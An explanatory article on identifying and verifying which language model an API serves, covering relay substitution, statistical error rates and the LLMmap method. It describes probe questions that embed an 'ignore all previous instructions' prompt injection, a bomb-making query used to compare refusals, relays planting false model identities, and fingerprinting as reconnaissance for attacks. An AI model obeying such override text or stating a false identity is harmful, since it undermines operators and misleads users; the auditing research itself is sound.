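# Identifying and verifying large language models by black-box queries, and how these tests go wrong

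## What does it mean to fingerprint a language model through its API?

Black-box fingerprinting means identifying the large language model behind an online service from the service's replies alone. A tester sends prompts and compares the replies with text from known models. The fingerprint is any measurable pattern that lets the tester recognise the model, such as a habit of phrasing, a number it picks unusually often when asked for a random one, or a wrong date it gives every time. Fingerprinting is needed because most developers use large models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The developer names a model in the request and gets text back. Bruckner (2026) observes in *One Token Is Enough* that this name is only a string, and that nothing in the exchange proves the advertised model wrote the answer.

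### Replies, settings and endpoints

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has produced so far. The probability of a whole reply y₁, y₂, …, y_T to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

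A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the serving software draws one, a step called sampling. Temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. If token i has a raw score zᵢ, its probability at temperature T is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). Suppose the prompt asks for a random number, and at temperature 1 the model puts 70% on "7" and 30% on "3". At temperature 0.5, the same scores give about 84% and 16%. At temperature 0, the software always takes the top token. This should make replies repeatable, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that API replies still vary at that setting.

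Operators also shift the distribution in ways the user may never learn about. They may add a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message, such as an instruction to act as a bank's assistant. They may also quantize the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16. Quantization saves memory and money, but it slightly changes the probabilities. An endpoint is an address that accepts prompts and returns a model's replies, together with the hidden instructions, settings, software and hardware behind it.

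Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, put the tester's difficulty in one line:

o ~ s(LLM_v(q))

The tester picks the query q, reads the output o, and tries to infer the model version v. The tester also doesn't know the prompting configuration s, which consists of the system prompt, the sampling settings, and any machinery around the model, such as a document search that feeds it extra text. A surprising reply might come from a different model version or just from a different prompting configuration.

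A black-box tester can repeat a query as often as the budget allows. They can also request a particular temperature, but Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, warn that an auditor cannot assume a suspect endpoint will use it. Some APIs also return token probabilities. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned probabilities for the top twenty tokens, while four providers, including Anthropic, returned none. The tester cannot see the weights, the provider's code or the routing logs. Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, cite near-perfect results for "white-box" methods, which read the weights directly, and much weaker results for methods that work from replies.

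### Who wants to know

Buyers have the clearest reason to fingerprint a model. They may buy access through a relay, a third party that resells access to models it does not make and decides which model serves each request. Among the sixteen commercial endpoints that Fang and colleagues tested, input prices in March 2026 ranged from $0.05 to $5.00 per million tokens. A relay that advertises a model at the top of that range but serves one at the bottom keeps the difference, and the customer still receives fluent text.

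Researchers buy from relays too. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 unofficial relays, which it calls shadow APIs, used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Researchers often use relays because official APIs are expensive, and some are unavailable in whole countries. But if an experiment reported as using GPT-5 actually ran on another model, nobody can reproduce it on GPT-5. An honest provider can cause the same problem by updating a model between two experiments without announcing it.

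Model owners want to find their models inside other people's products so that they can enforce their licences. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, but Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) argue in *TRAP* that such terms mean little if the owner cannot detect the model. Sometimes a model can be identified without a fingerprint. In March 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer intercepted Cursor's traffic within hours and found the Kimi model's identifier in a request. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed the model's origin, adding that only about a quarter of the computing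 effort behind the final model came from the base.

Security testers use fingerprinting for reconnaissance. Pasquini and colleagues named LLMmap after Nmap, the standard tool for discovering what software a remote machine runs. An attacker who learns that a chatbot runs on an open-weight model can download a copy and tune attacks against it before trying them on the chatbot. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulatory use, in which an authority has already audited a model in one configuration and wants to recognise it elsewhere without repeating the audit.

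### Asking the model its name

The obvious test is to ask. Pasquini and colleagues tried it on the models in their study and found that only a small subset, mostly open-source ones, gave their own name or origin, and usually just the family name without size or version. Others gave somebody else's. These are six of the fourteen examples they list:

| Model | Actual maker | Identity in its replies |
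|---|---|---|
| falcon-40b-instruct | Technology Innovation Institute | OpenAI |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | Upstage | GPT-3 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | Microsoft | GPT-4 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | DeepMind |
| gemma-1.1-7b-it | Google | Jasper / GPT-3 |
| aya-23-8B | Cohere | Coral |

Only the last row has the right maker, since Coral is another Cohere model. Models usually misidentify themselves because they were trained on text that another model wrote and learned that model's name from it.

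Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and plain questions have worked better since. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named their model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact model. Indirect questions can still produce false answers. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures, followed up as many as three times, and counted how often a model flatly stated a false identity. The rate ranged from 0% to 82% across sixteen models, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest. It fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between two versions of Qwen. Because the prompts were designed to make models answer wrongly, these rates measure how shallow the trained identity is and are a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get a wrong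 name.

Even if every model knew its name, a dishonest relay could write a false one into the system prompt. Gubri and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, which then presented themselves as Anthropic's Claude. Asking for the name also wouldn't reveal the most likely swap, a small or heavily quantized version in place of the full model, because both have the same family name. When Cai and colleagues asked models directly for their parameter count or quantization, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded.

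A fingerprinting method can use a model's answer about its identity even when the answer is false. Phi-3-mini names GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly names Phi, so the false answer distinguishes the two rather well. Pasquini and colleagues kept "Who created you?" as a probe for this reason.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fingerprinting, which relies on a model's intrinsic characteristics, from watermarking, which deliberately embeds a signal in the training data, the weights or the generated text. A watermark may be a slight statistical bias in word choice that a matching detector can pick up, or a planted trigger, where the owner trains the model to give a secret reply to a secret prompt. A customer of a relay can't add either kind, because both need the cooperation of whoever controls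 the model and must be added before the copy in question is released.

Papers do not consistently follow this usage. Liu and colleagues note that one paper calls a trigger-and-reply mechanism "instructional fingerprinting" while another calls the same mechanism "backdoor watermarking". Gubri and colleagues' method is a fingerprint under this definition, although it resembles a planted trigger, because it leaves the model unchanged. They search for an odd string of tokens that makes the model, and ideally no other, give a chosen answer. They need the model's weights to find the string, but can then run the test through the API alone.

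### Naming a model and checking a claim

Suppose a restaurant pours its house wine from an unmarked carafe, and a guest wants to know what it is.

In closed-set identification, the tester assumes that the model is one of a known set whose outputs they have already seen, and names the best fit. LLMmap does this for 42 model versions, with over 95% accuracy from eight queries.

Now suppose the carafe could hold any wine in the world, so the guest has to be able to answer "none that I know". This is open-set identification, where the unknown model may be missing from the tester's database of enrolled models (those whose fingerprints are already on file). The extra answer makes the job much harder. Richardeau and colleagues, who try to recognise particular configurations as well as models, named the right one of 237 in 77% of cases from 32 queries. When they left 10% of the configurations out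 of the database, their method caught only 41% of the missing ones, and only 23% of those it labelled "unseen" were actually missing.

Same-model verification tests a claim that an API serves a particular model. The tester sends the same queries to the API and to a reference endpoint, which is a trusted source of the claimed model, such as the maker's own API or the published weights, and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know about other models, but a mismatch does not reveal which model the API is serving. The test can also wrongly pass a closely related model whose outputs are nearly identical, or wrongly fail the claimed model because the way the provider runs it has changed its outputs.

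Fingerprinting requires a definition of "the same model", and testers use different ones. Bruckner separates the checkpoint (one particular set of weights), the endpoint that serves it, and the family of checkpoints with shared ancestry. A licence holder mostly cares about ancestry, so Composer 2 counts as a descendant of Kimi K2.5 however much training Cursor added. But a customer who paid a relay for Kimi K2.5 and received Composer 2 would call it a swap. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a stricter standard still, comparing whole distributions of replies, so a quantized copy of the right model counts as different.

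Richardeau and colleagues give a case where the definitions conflict. They ran LLMmap on models whose weights had been edited to disable refusals, and it generally returned the name of the original, safe model. That answer is correct for a copyright owner but would badly mislead a regulator who had approved the safe version.

### A map of the methods

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) suggest in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* that black-box methods differ mainly in which behavioural signal they measure. Grouped by signal, most methods fall into six families.

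| Signal | What the tester does | Example | How it decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to a fixed question bank | Puts the same few questions to every model and compares the replies | Pasquini and colleagues | Classifier or nearest neighbour |
| Whole output distributions | Collects many replies to ordinary prompts from two endpoints and compares the two piles | Gao and colleagues | Hypothesis test |
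| "Random" choices | Asks for random numbers, words or coin flips and measures the bias | Bruckner | Threshold |
| Factual recall | Asks for obscure figures that the reference repeats reliably, right or wrong | Fang and colleagues | Hypothesis test |
| Reactions to altered prompts | Changes words in a prompt and measures how the reply moves | Shao and colleagues | Similarity score with a cut-off |
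| Optimised trigger prompts | Sends a computed string that draws a preset answer from one model | Gubri and colleagues | Match with the preset answer |

Some newer methods belong to these families. *SetPrint* (2026), for example, compares two models by how each responds to the same perturbed queries. Others are harder to classify. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) object to fixed questions because a medical assistant may refuse a coding question whichever model it runs on. They generate questions about the service's subject, use its replies to build further probes, and look for the candidate model whose behaviour is most consistent with those replies.

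The result of a fingerprint test depends on the decision rule as well as the signal. A nearest-neighbour rule measures the distance from the unknown fingerprint to every enrolled one and returns the closest. Without a cut-off, it returns an enrolled model even when the unknown model was never enrolled. A threshold rule accepts a claimed identity when the distance to the claimed model's fingerprint is at most some value τ. The choice of τ sets the trade-off between wrongly accepting models and wrongly rejecting them.

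A hypothesis test starts from a null hypothesis, here the assumption that both endpoints serve the same model. The tester calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the assumption were true, and rejects the assumption when that probability falls below a preset level, commonly 5%. Failing to reject the assumption does not prove it. When the procedure of Fang and colleagues returns "same", there were too few discrepancies to exceed the reference model's own noise, which can also happen when a different model gives mostly the same answers.

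## When is a result a false positive?

Papers on model fingerprinting use "false positive" for opposite mistakes, because they differ on which result counts as positive. In some, a positive result means that two endpoints match, so a false positive is a match reported between endpoints that differ. In others, it means that the tester has caught a substitution, so a false positive is a substitution reported when none took place.

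### Errors in naming a model

Suppose a database holds fingerprints of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, and a tester queries an unfamiliar chatbot. If the chatbot runs on Llama 3 and the method returns "Qwen 3", the method has confused two known models. This is the only possible error in closed-set identification. Open-set identification can also produce a false match for an unknown model, such as returning "Qwen 3" when the chatbot runs on Kimi K2, which is not in the database. And it can reject a known model, such as returning "none of these" when the chatbot runs on Llama 3.

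If a tester sets the method to answer "none of these" more readily, it will catch more models that are missing from the database but also reject more that are in it. The open-set results of Richardeau and colleagues show that this trade-off can be large. Out of every 1,000 test samples, about 96 came from configurations missing from the database. The method labelled about 39 of those "unseen", but it also gave that label to about 133 samples from configurations in the database, roughly 15% of all the known samples.

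Richardeau and colleagues treat "unseen" as the positive answer, so those 133 are their false positives. If they had treated a match with the database as positive, the false positives would instead have been the 57 unseen samples that were given a known name.

### Errors in checking a claim

A same-model verification test can wrongly flag an endpoint that serves the claimed model (a false alarm) or wrongly pass one that serves a different model (a missed substitution).

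Bruckner uses the term as in biometrics, the field behind fingerprint scanners and face recognition, where a positive result is a match. A genuine trial compares a model with itself, an impostor trial compares it with another model, and a false positive is an impostor trial that results in a match. Fang and colleagues use the term as in auditing. Their false-positive rate is the probability of the verdict "different" when the two endpoints are consistent.

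| Endpoint | Verdict | "Positive" = same model (biometric usage) | "Positive" = substitution detected (audit usage) | Plain name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Same | True positive | True negative | Correct pass |
| Honest | Different | False negative | **False positive** | False alarm |
| Swapped | Same | **False positive** | False negative | Missed substitution |
| Swapped | Different | True negative | True positive | Detected substitution |

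A promise of "at most 5% false positives" protects different people in different papers. Fang and colleagues prioritize a low false positive rate because a false accusation harms an honest provider. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether a relay passes on the amount of reasoning a customer requested. It sets a 5% upper bound on the probability of "false certification", in which a relay reduces the reasoning but still gets a certificate. This bound protects the customer, but it doesn't limit how often an honest relay fails to get a certificate.

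Either rate means little on its own, because moving the threshold τ lowers one and raises the other. Bruckner summarises the trade-off with the equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where the share of genuine trials rejected equals the share of impostor trials accepted. Bruckner split the answers from each of 165 models in half. Comparing the two halves from the same model gave 165 genuine trials, and comparing halves from different models gave 27,060 impostor trials. The equal error rate was 7.3%, which means about 12 genuine trials were rejected and about 1,975 impostor trials were accepted.

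This number is convenient for comparing methods, but few auditors would want to work at that threshold. Someone about to accuse a relay in public needs far fewer false alarms and will accept more missed substitutions. The 7.3% is also optimistic for a relay with its own settings, because both halves of each genuine pair came from the same mix of providers. When Bruckner took the reference from a different provider, the chance that a random genuine pair lies closer together than a random impostor pair fell from 97.1% to 88.0%.

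### What counts as the same model?

To count errors at all, a tester has to know which endpoints are honest, and that depends on which definition of "the same model" applies. Four common ones give different answers for the same endpoint:

| What the endpoint serves | Same weights? | Same weights, lower precision allowed? | Same behaviour at the endpoint? | Same ancestry? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed weights with an added system prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
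| An 8-bit copy of the claimed weights | No | Yes | Not exactly | Yes |
| A fine-tuned derivative | No | No | No | Yes |
| An unrelated model | No | No | No | No |

The same result can be a success or a failure, depending on whether a quantized copy counts as the same model. Fang and colleagues tested nine providers that served quantized copies of two models, and KBF flagged none of them. They count this as robustness, but a customer who had paid for full precision would count nine missed substitutions.

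Some tests build tolerance into the null hypothesis. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial Llama endpoints, they accepted either of two reference versions as legitimate, one with 32-bit weights and one with 16-bit weights. This null hypothesis is composite, meaning that any one of several legitimate deployments satisfies it. They compared the endpoint with each version, got two p-values (the probabilities of so large a difference by chance), and rejected only if both fell below the level α. This limits false alarms because, if the endpoint serves the 32-bit version, the chance that both p-values fall below α can't exceed the chance that the 32-bit one does, which is at most α.

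*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) goes much further, listing 16 to 19 legitimate deployments with various temperatures and precisions, a default system prompt, and penalties for repetition. It works out how many odd-looking replies each deployment produces when the model is genuine, and sets the alarm threshold by the deployment that produces the most.

A wide list of honest practices lowers a test's detection power, the probability of catching a real substitution. When Mei and colleagues calibrated two older tests on the same list, neither could detect a relay that swapped the model in 10% of 200 requests. But a test can falsely flag any honest practice missing from the list. When the list omitted repetition penalties, the method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in up to 27% of audits.

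### An honest relay with its own system prompt

Consider a relay that serves exactly the advertised weights at full precision, but puts a sentence before every conversation asking for short, polite answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test a strict null hypothesis:

H₀: P_sus(· | x, c) = P_ref(· | x, c) for every audited request (x, c)

Here x is the prompt, c is the tester's requested settings, and the two P's are the probability distributions over replies at the suspect and reference endpoints. The extra sentence changes the model's input, so it will almost certainly shift some of the probabilities, which makes H₀ false.

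Suppose that, when asked for a random number, the reference returns "7" in 70% of its replies and an honest relay returns it in 64%. An ordinary comparison of two proportions at the 5% level has about a 15% chance of flagging the relay with 100 replies from each endpoint, and about an 81% chance with 1,000. Collecting more replies therefore makes the honest relay more likely to fail. The test is still working correctly, because the two distributions do differ.

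Miao and colleagues count a false positive only when the test rejects an endpoint that serves the claimed model "under the reference configuration". Their false-positive rate therefore excludes rejections caused by an added system prompt, even if the relay serves the claimed model. They describe the audit as a check on the endpoint's behaviour and say that it cannot, by itself, distinguish a swapped model from an added wrapper or tool.

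Fang and colleagues use an operational null hypothesis instead. The suspect endpoint counts as consistent with the reference if its behaviour stays within the variation the tester has measured in the reference, including reasonable differences in wrappers, temperature and hardware. A request for short, polite answers shouldn't change the obscure figures used in KBF's questions, such as the boiling point of a particular compound, so the relay passes.

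This tolerance has limits too. When Fang and colleagues added a system prompt asking for approximate answers, Kimi K2 did not match the stored answer on 20% of the questions and failed the test. They also count a relay as a different endpoint when it secretly adds document search or tools to a bare model, even if the weights are right.

A test can also tolerate the extra sentence by keeping strict equality but comparing something the sentence is unlikely to affect. *AgentProv* (2026) offers the model several software tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. The null hypothesis is that both endpoints choose tools with the same probabilities. A system prompt can change the wording of every reply without changing which tool the model picks.

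Which of these standards is right depends on what the seller promised, so no statistical argument can settle it. One provider in the study by Mei and colleagues states in its documentation that it adds a system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged that provider in 79% of simulated audits with short replies and 99% with longer ones. Those results are false alarms for a customer who had read the documentation, but if the customer had ordered the model without a system prompt, the test correctly detected a change, though not a swapped model.

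### What a significance level guarantees

A nearest-neighbour rule accepts a claim about which model is running if the claimed model is the closest entry in the database. The rule has no setting for the false-alarm rate. Fang and colleagues used LLMmap this way, and 5 of 16 endpoints that served the claimed model failed the test.

The error rates of such a rule depend on which other models are in the database, so the tester hasn't chosen them. If the claimed model is the only entry, every endpoint passes, including those that serve a different model. If the database also holds a nearly identical sibling, an honest endpoint will fail almost half the time because it matches the sibling more closely.

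A threshold rule is better because the tester can set τ so that, say, 5% of genuine trials fail. But this rate is measured on past trials, and it applies to a new endpoint only if that endpoint differs from the reference in the same ways as the genuine pairs in those trials differed.

A valid hypothesis test offers an actual guarantee:

P(p-value ≤ α, if H₀ is true) ≤ α

The tester computes the p-value on the assumption that both endpoints serve the same model, so the bound doesn't depend on which other models exist or how similar they are. It does depend on whether H₀ fairly describes honest endpoints, which it didn't for the relay with the system prompt, and on how the tester collects and counts the replies.

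KBF's main test treats the answers as independent, although the questions are sent in groups of ten. Suppose an honest endpoint misses the stored answer 5% of the time, which is also the error rate the test allows for. With 300 independent questions, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. In the extreme case where the ten answers in a group are always right or wrong together, there are only 30 independent observations, and the false-alarm rate rises to about 19%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that something shared within a request could affect several answers at once. They ask readers to interpret the p-values under the independence assumption, and they report separate trials on honest endpoints as further evidence.

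The guarantee also says nothing about missed substitutions. As Mei and colleagues point out, a test can avoid false alarms by never flagging anything.

### How many flags are correct?

Even a valid test at the 5% level doesn't make a flag 95% likely to be correct. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 100 cheat, with a method that detects 95% of cheats and raises false alarms on 5% of honest endpoints. It flags 95 of the cheats. It also flags 45 of the 900 honest endpoints, so only 95 of the 140 flags, or 68%, are correct. In general, if a share π of endpoints cheat, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f:

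P(cheating, given a flag) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If only 10 of the 1,000 endpoints cheat, the same method produces about 9 or 10 correct flags and 49 or 50 false ones, so just 16% of the flags are correct. The test's error rates haven't changed, but honest endpoints outnumber cheating ones by so much that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

Testing the 140 flagged endpoints again can remove most of the false positives. If errors in the second round are independent of those in the first, about 90 of the cheating endpoints and 2 of the honest ones will fail twice, so 98% of the remaining flags will be correct. But retesting only helps when the false positives came from unlucky samples. If they came from a lasting difference such as a system prompt, the same honest endpoints will fail again. For example, retesting would rarely clear the provider that API-TAIL flagged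 in 99% of audits.

### Zero errors in a small trial

KBF raised no false alarm in 16 trials on honest endpoints. The true rate could still be well above zero. If it were f, the chance of 16 clean trials in a row would be (1 − f)¹⁶. This falls to 5% when f is about 17%, so with 95% confidence the trials rule out only rates above 17%. For n clean trials, the limit is:

f_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

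In September 2026, Fang and colleagues ran 28 more such trials, again without a false alarm. The 44 trials so far lower the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to about 6.6%. Getting it below 1% would take 299 trials in total, all without a false alarm.

These limits assume that the trials are independent and share one underlying rate, and neither is quite true here. The 28 newer trials retest 15 of the original 16 models with new questions, so the 44 trials cover only 29 different models. The rate also varies between models. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues tested 16 models under five configurations each and got 2 false alarms in 80 trials (2.5%). Both came from the five trials of GLM-4.7-Flash, which often disagrees with its own earlier answers.

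*IMMACULATE* (2026) faces the same difficulty with a much smaller target. Its audit uses verifiable computation, in which a server proves that it ran the calculation it claims, and aims for fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 requests. The experiments covered only thousands of honest requests, all of which passed. Zero errors in 3,000 requests, for instance, would put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, a hundred times the target. The paper therefore fits a statistical model to the most extreme scores among the honest requests and extrapolates from it. The estimate is below the target, but its accuracy depends on the fitted model.

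### More tests, more chances of error

An auditor who tests an honest relay once a month at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year, if the monthly errors are independent. Testing many relays also makes a false alarm more likely. Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints at the 1% level. If all had been honest, a single independent test of each would have had a 27% chance of flagging at least one. At the 5% level, the chance would have been 80%.

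The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Gao and colleagues used it to combine results from three sets of prompts, so an endpoint failed only if it failed on at least one set at a level of 0.01/3. They also repeated each test on ten samples and required a rejection on at least half of them.

Miao and colleagues use five multiple-choice questions, each with its own p-value. Flagging a relay whenever any one of the five fell below 5% would produce false alarms up to 23% of the time with independent questions. They combine the p-values p₁, …, p_J into one number with the Cauchy combination test:

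T = (1/J) × Σ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)], combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

Here π is the circle constant. The tangent turns a very small p-value into a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. For p-values of 0.004, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the first tangent is about 80 and the others lie between −1 and 1. The combined p-value is 0.02, low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

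Stopping early is a less visible form of repeated testing. A tester who checks the p-value after every batch of replies and stops as soon as it drops below 5% will get a false positive more than 5% of the time, because each check is another chance for one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, which allow for repeated checks. An e-value is a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. It works like a gambler's money. Someone who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. An auditor who raises the alarm only when such a running score reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5%, however often they check.

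A larger database also means more comparisons, and so more false matches. Bruckner's equal-error threshold accepts 7.3% of impostor pairs. If a tester used it to look up a model missing from a database of 165, that model would match about 12 of the enrolled models on average. Keeping the chance of any false match below 5% would require a rate of about 0.03% per comparison, and a threshold that strict would also reject many models that are in the database.

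## How does a database of fingerprints name an unknown model?

A tester builds a fingerprint database by querying known models and storing a summary of each one's replies. To identify the model behind an unknown service, the tester sends it the same queries and looks for the stored summary that best matches its replies. LLMmap, the method of Pasquini and colleagues, works this way, and several later papers compare their methods with it.

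### Choosing the questions

A good question draws different answers from different models, but much the same answer from one model whatever system prompt or temperature surrounds it. "Write a poem" fails the second requirement, because even one model writes a new poem each time. "What is two plus two?" fails the first. Pasquini and colleagues write the two requirements as:

maximise over q: E[d(LLM_v(q), LLM_v′(q))], for pairs of models v and v′

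minimise over q: E[d(s(LLM_v(q)), s′(LLM_v(q)))], for pairs of prompting configurations s and s′

Here d measures how far apart two replies are, and E is the average over all such pairs.

A greedy search chose the questions from about 50 promising candidates, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT. The search first trains a classifier on each question alone and keeps the question that gives the highest accuracy. It then tries adding each remaining question, keeps the best pair, and continues in the same way. Reaching eight questions takes roughly 370 rounds of training. The search can keep a question that is weak by itself if it separates models that the others confuse, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best eight.

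Four of the eight questions ask the model who created it, exactly which model it is, how large its training dataset was, and when its data ends. Models often invent the answers, but the invented answers tend to differ between models. Another question asks how to build a bomb, because models word their refusals differently. Two ask about settled matters, climate change and whether 9/11 was real, to draw out the opinions that safety training instils. The last is a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish, to show how the model handles the mixture.

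Three of the questions begin with a string of brackets and an order to ignore all previous instructions. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to override the operator's system prompt. Adding it to the question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%, because the answer then depended less on the system prompt.

### Turning replies into a fingerprint

To measure the distance between replies, LLMmap first turns text into numbers with an embedding model. This is a neural network that converts text into a list of numbers (a vector), giving texts with similar content similar vectors. LLMmap converts the query and the reply into 1,024 numbers each, joins the two vectors, and compresses the result to 384 numbers. Including the query helps when a tester rephrases a question to get past a filter.

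The eight compressed vectors, one for each question, then go into a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. This network combines them into a single vector of 384 numbers, which is the fingerprint. The transformer has about 8 million parameters, so it runs on an ordinary computer.

The two versions of the method train the transformer differently. In the closed-set version, a final layer uses the fingerprint to choose one of 42 model names, and training rewards the right choice. In the database version, Pasquini and colleagues use contrastive training on pairs of reply sets. Training moves two fingerprints closer together if the replies came from the same model under different configurations, and farther apart if they came from different models. The transformer therefore learns to discount the effects of a system prompt and keep the differences between models. Because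 it learns a way to compare replies rather than a list of names, it can also fingerprint a model that wasn't in its training data.

The training data came from 42 model versions popular in 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many open-weight models. Pasquini and colleagues ran each under 75 prompting configurations, which gave 3,150 sets of eight replies. Each configuration combined a random temperature between 0 and 1, a penalty on repeated words and one of 60 system prompts. About a fifth also included retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step. The tests used different configurations, with no system prompts or templates from training. The accuracies below therefore measure how well LLMmap recognises a model under new configurations of the same kinds.

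To enrol a model v, the tester runs the eight questions under several configurations and averages the resulting fingerprints:

x_v = (1/n) × Σ f(T_s), summed over the n configurations s

Here T_s is the set of questions and replies under configuration s, and f is the trained network. Averaging cancels some of the effect of any single system prompt. To identify an unknown service, the tester computes its fingerprint x and returns the enrolled model whose average is nearest:

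answer = the v that minimises d(x, x_v)

The distance d depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Enrolling another model only requires adding a row to the database, not retraining the network. LLMmap is named after Nmap, which identifies operating systems from a database that its users extend in the same way.

### The accuracy of LLMmap

The closed-set version identified the right model 95.3% of the time on average. Three questions were enough for about 90% accuracy, and accuracy levelled off at eight. It did worst on Meta's Llama 3 70B, at about 85%, mostly because it confused the model with a fine-tuned derivative. Choosing the questions carefully mainly reduced the number of queries needed. The same network still reached 90% with 30 ordinary prompts, such as requests to recommend a film, drawn at random from a public collection.

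The database version was right 91% of the time for models in the network's training data and 81.2% of the time for models enrolled after training. Pasquini and colleagues measured the second figure by training the network on 41 of the 42 models, then enrolling the remaining one and trying to recognise it. They repeated this for every model. Accuracy was almost the same, 81.7%, for ten newer models from makers such as IBM and Meta.

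In both tests, the right answer was always in the database, and the method couldn't answer "none of these". The LLMmap paper calls the tests "open-set" because the database can grow. The 91% and 81.2% therefore measure how well LLMmap picks from a list that can be extended, not how it handles models that aren't on the list.

LLMmap has done much worse on newer models and more elaborate services. Li and colleagues tested it on 12 models under 18 system prompts, and it identified the right model from 27 candidates in 36.6% of cases. Part of the drop comes from their set-up, which used a single general system prompt to produce each candidate's reference fingerprint. When they drew the references from all the other system prompts and cut the list to 12 candidates, accuracy rose to 57.4%.

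*Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap's released network to trace 22 suspect models to the models they derive from. The network ranked the true parent first for 5 of them and in the top three for 11. This was a hard test for LLMmap because it had been trained to separate fine-tuned derivatives from their parents when both were among its 42 training models. LLMmap's original accuracies are best read as results for the models of 2023 and 2024. The method is still in use, for instance in Zhang and colleagues' audit of shadow APIs.

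### When the model isn't in the database

Suppose a database holds three models, and an unknown service's fingerprint lies at distances 0.62, 0.71 and 0.80 from them. A nearest-entry lookup returns the first model. It would return the same model if the distances were 0.02, 0.71 and 0.80, although only the second case looks like a real match. Some entry is always nearest, so a service that runs a model missing from the database always produces a false match. The method therefore needs a separate step that can reject the nearest entry, even with a longer list of candidates or a better network.

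Pasquini and colleagues tried setting a cut-off on the distance, but found that no single value worked because the typical distance varies from model to model. Suppose that genuine copies of model A usually lie within 0.1 of its stored fingerprint, while those of model B lie around 0.4 from theirs because B's style changes with every system prompt. A cut-off of 0.25 would reject most genuine copies of B and still accept an unrelated model 0.2 from A's fingerprint.

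They instead used a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its inputs are six summaries of the unknown fingerprint's distances to every entry in the database: the mean, minimum, maximum, variance, standard deviation and entropy (a measure of how evenly the distances are spread). A service that is close to one entry and far from the rest produces a different pattern from one that is moderately far from everything. Because the forest uses only these summaries, it doesn't need retraining whenever the database grows.

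Pasquini and colleagues trained the forest on distances computed twice for each model, once with the model's own entry in the database and once without, so half of the examples were "seen" and half "unseen". On the ten newer models, again split evenly, the forest was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The forest's "unseen" label is less reliable when most services run enrolled models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 services run a model that is missing from the database, and the forest errs equally often on missing and enrolled models. It would correctly label about 82 of the 100 as unseen, but it would also wrongly give that label to about 159 of the other 900. Only about a third of its "unseen" labels would be correct.

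Pasquini and colleagues consider models missing from the database a specialised problem, which arises only in the short time between a model's release and the addition of its fingerprint. That is plausible for well-known public models if many people contribute to the database. It is less plausible for a bank's in-house fine-tuned model, which may never have a public endpoint through which anyone could fingerprint it and add it under its own name.

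Later methods also separate the two decisions. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026), which identifies the models inside coding agents, first picks the highest-scoring enrolled model c*, then computes a score q for how far the evidence supports accepting it:

answer = c* if q ≥ θ, otherwise "unknown"

The detector that computes q learns from examples of enrolled models and of "development unknowns", which are models missing from the database. The final test includes unknown models that were not used to build the detector or set θ. Otherwise, the detector could learn to recognise the particular unknown models in its test and then fail on new ones.

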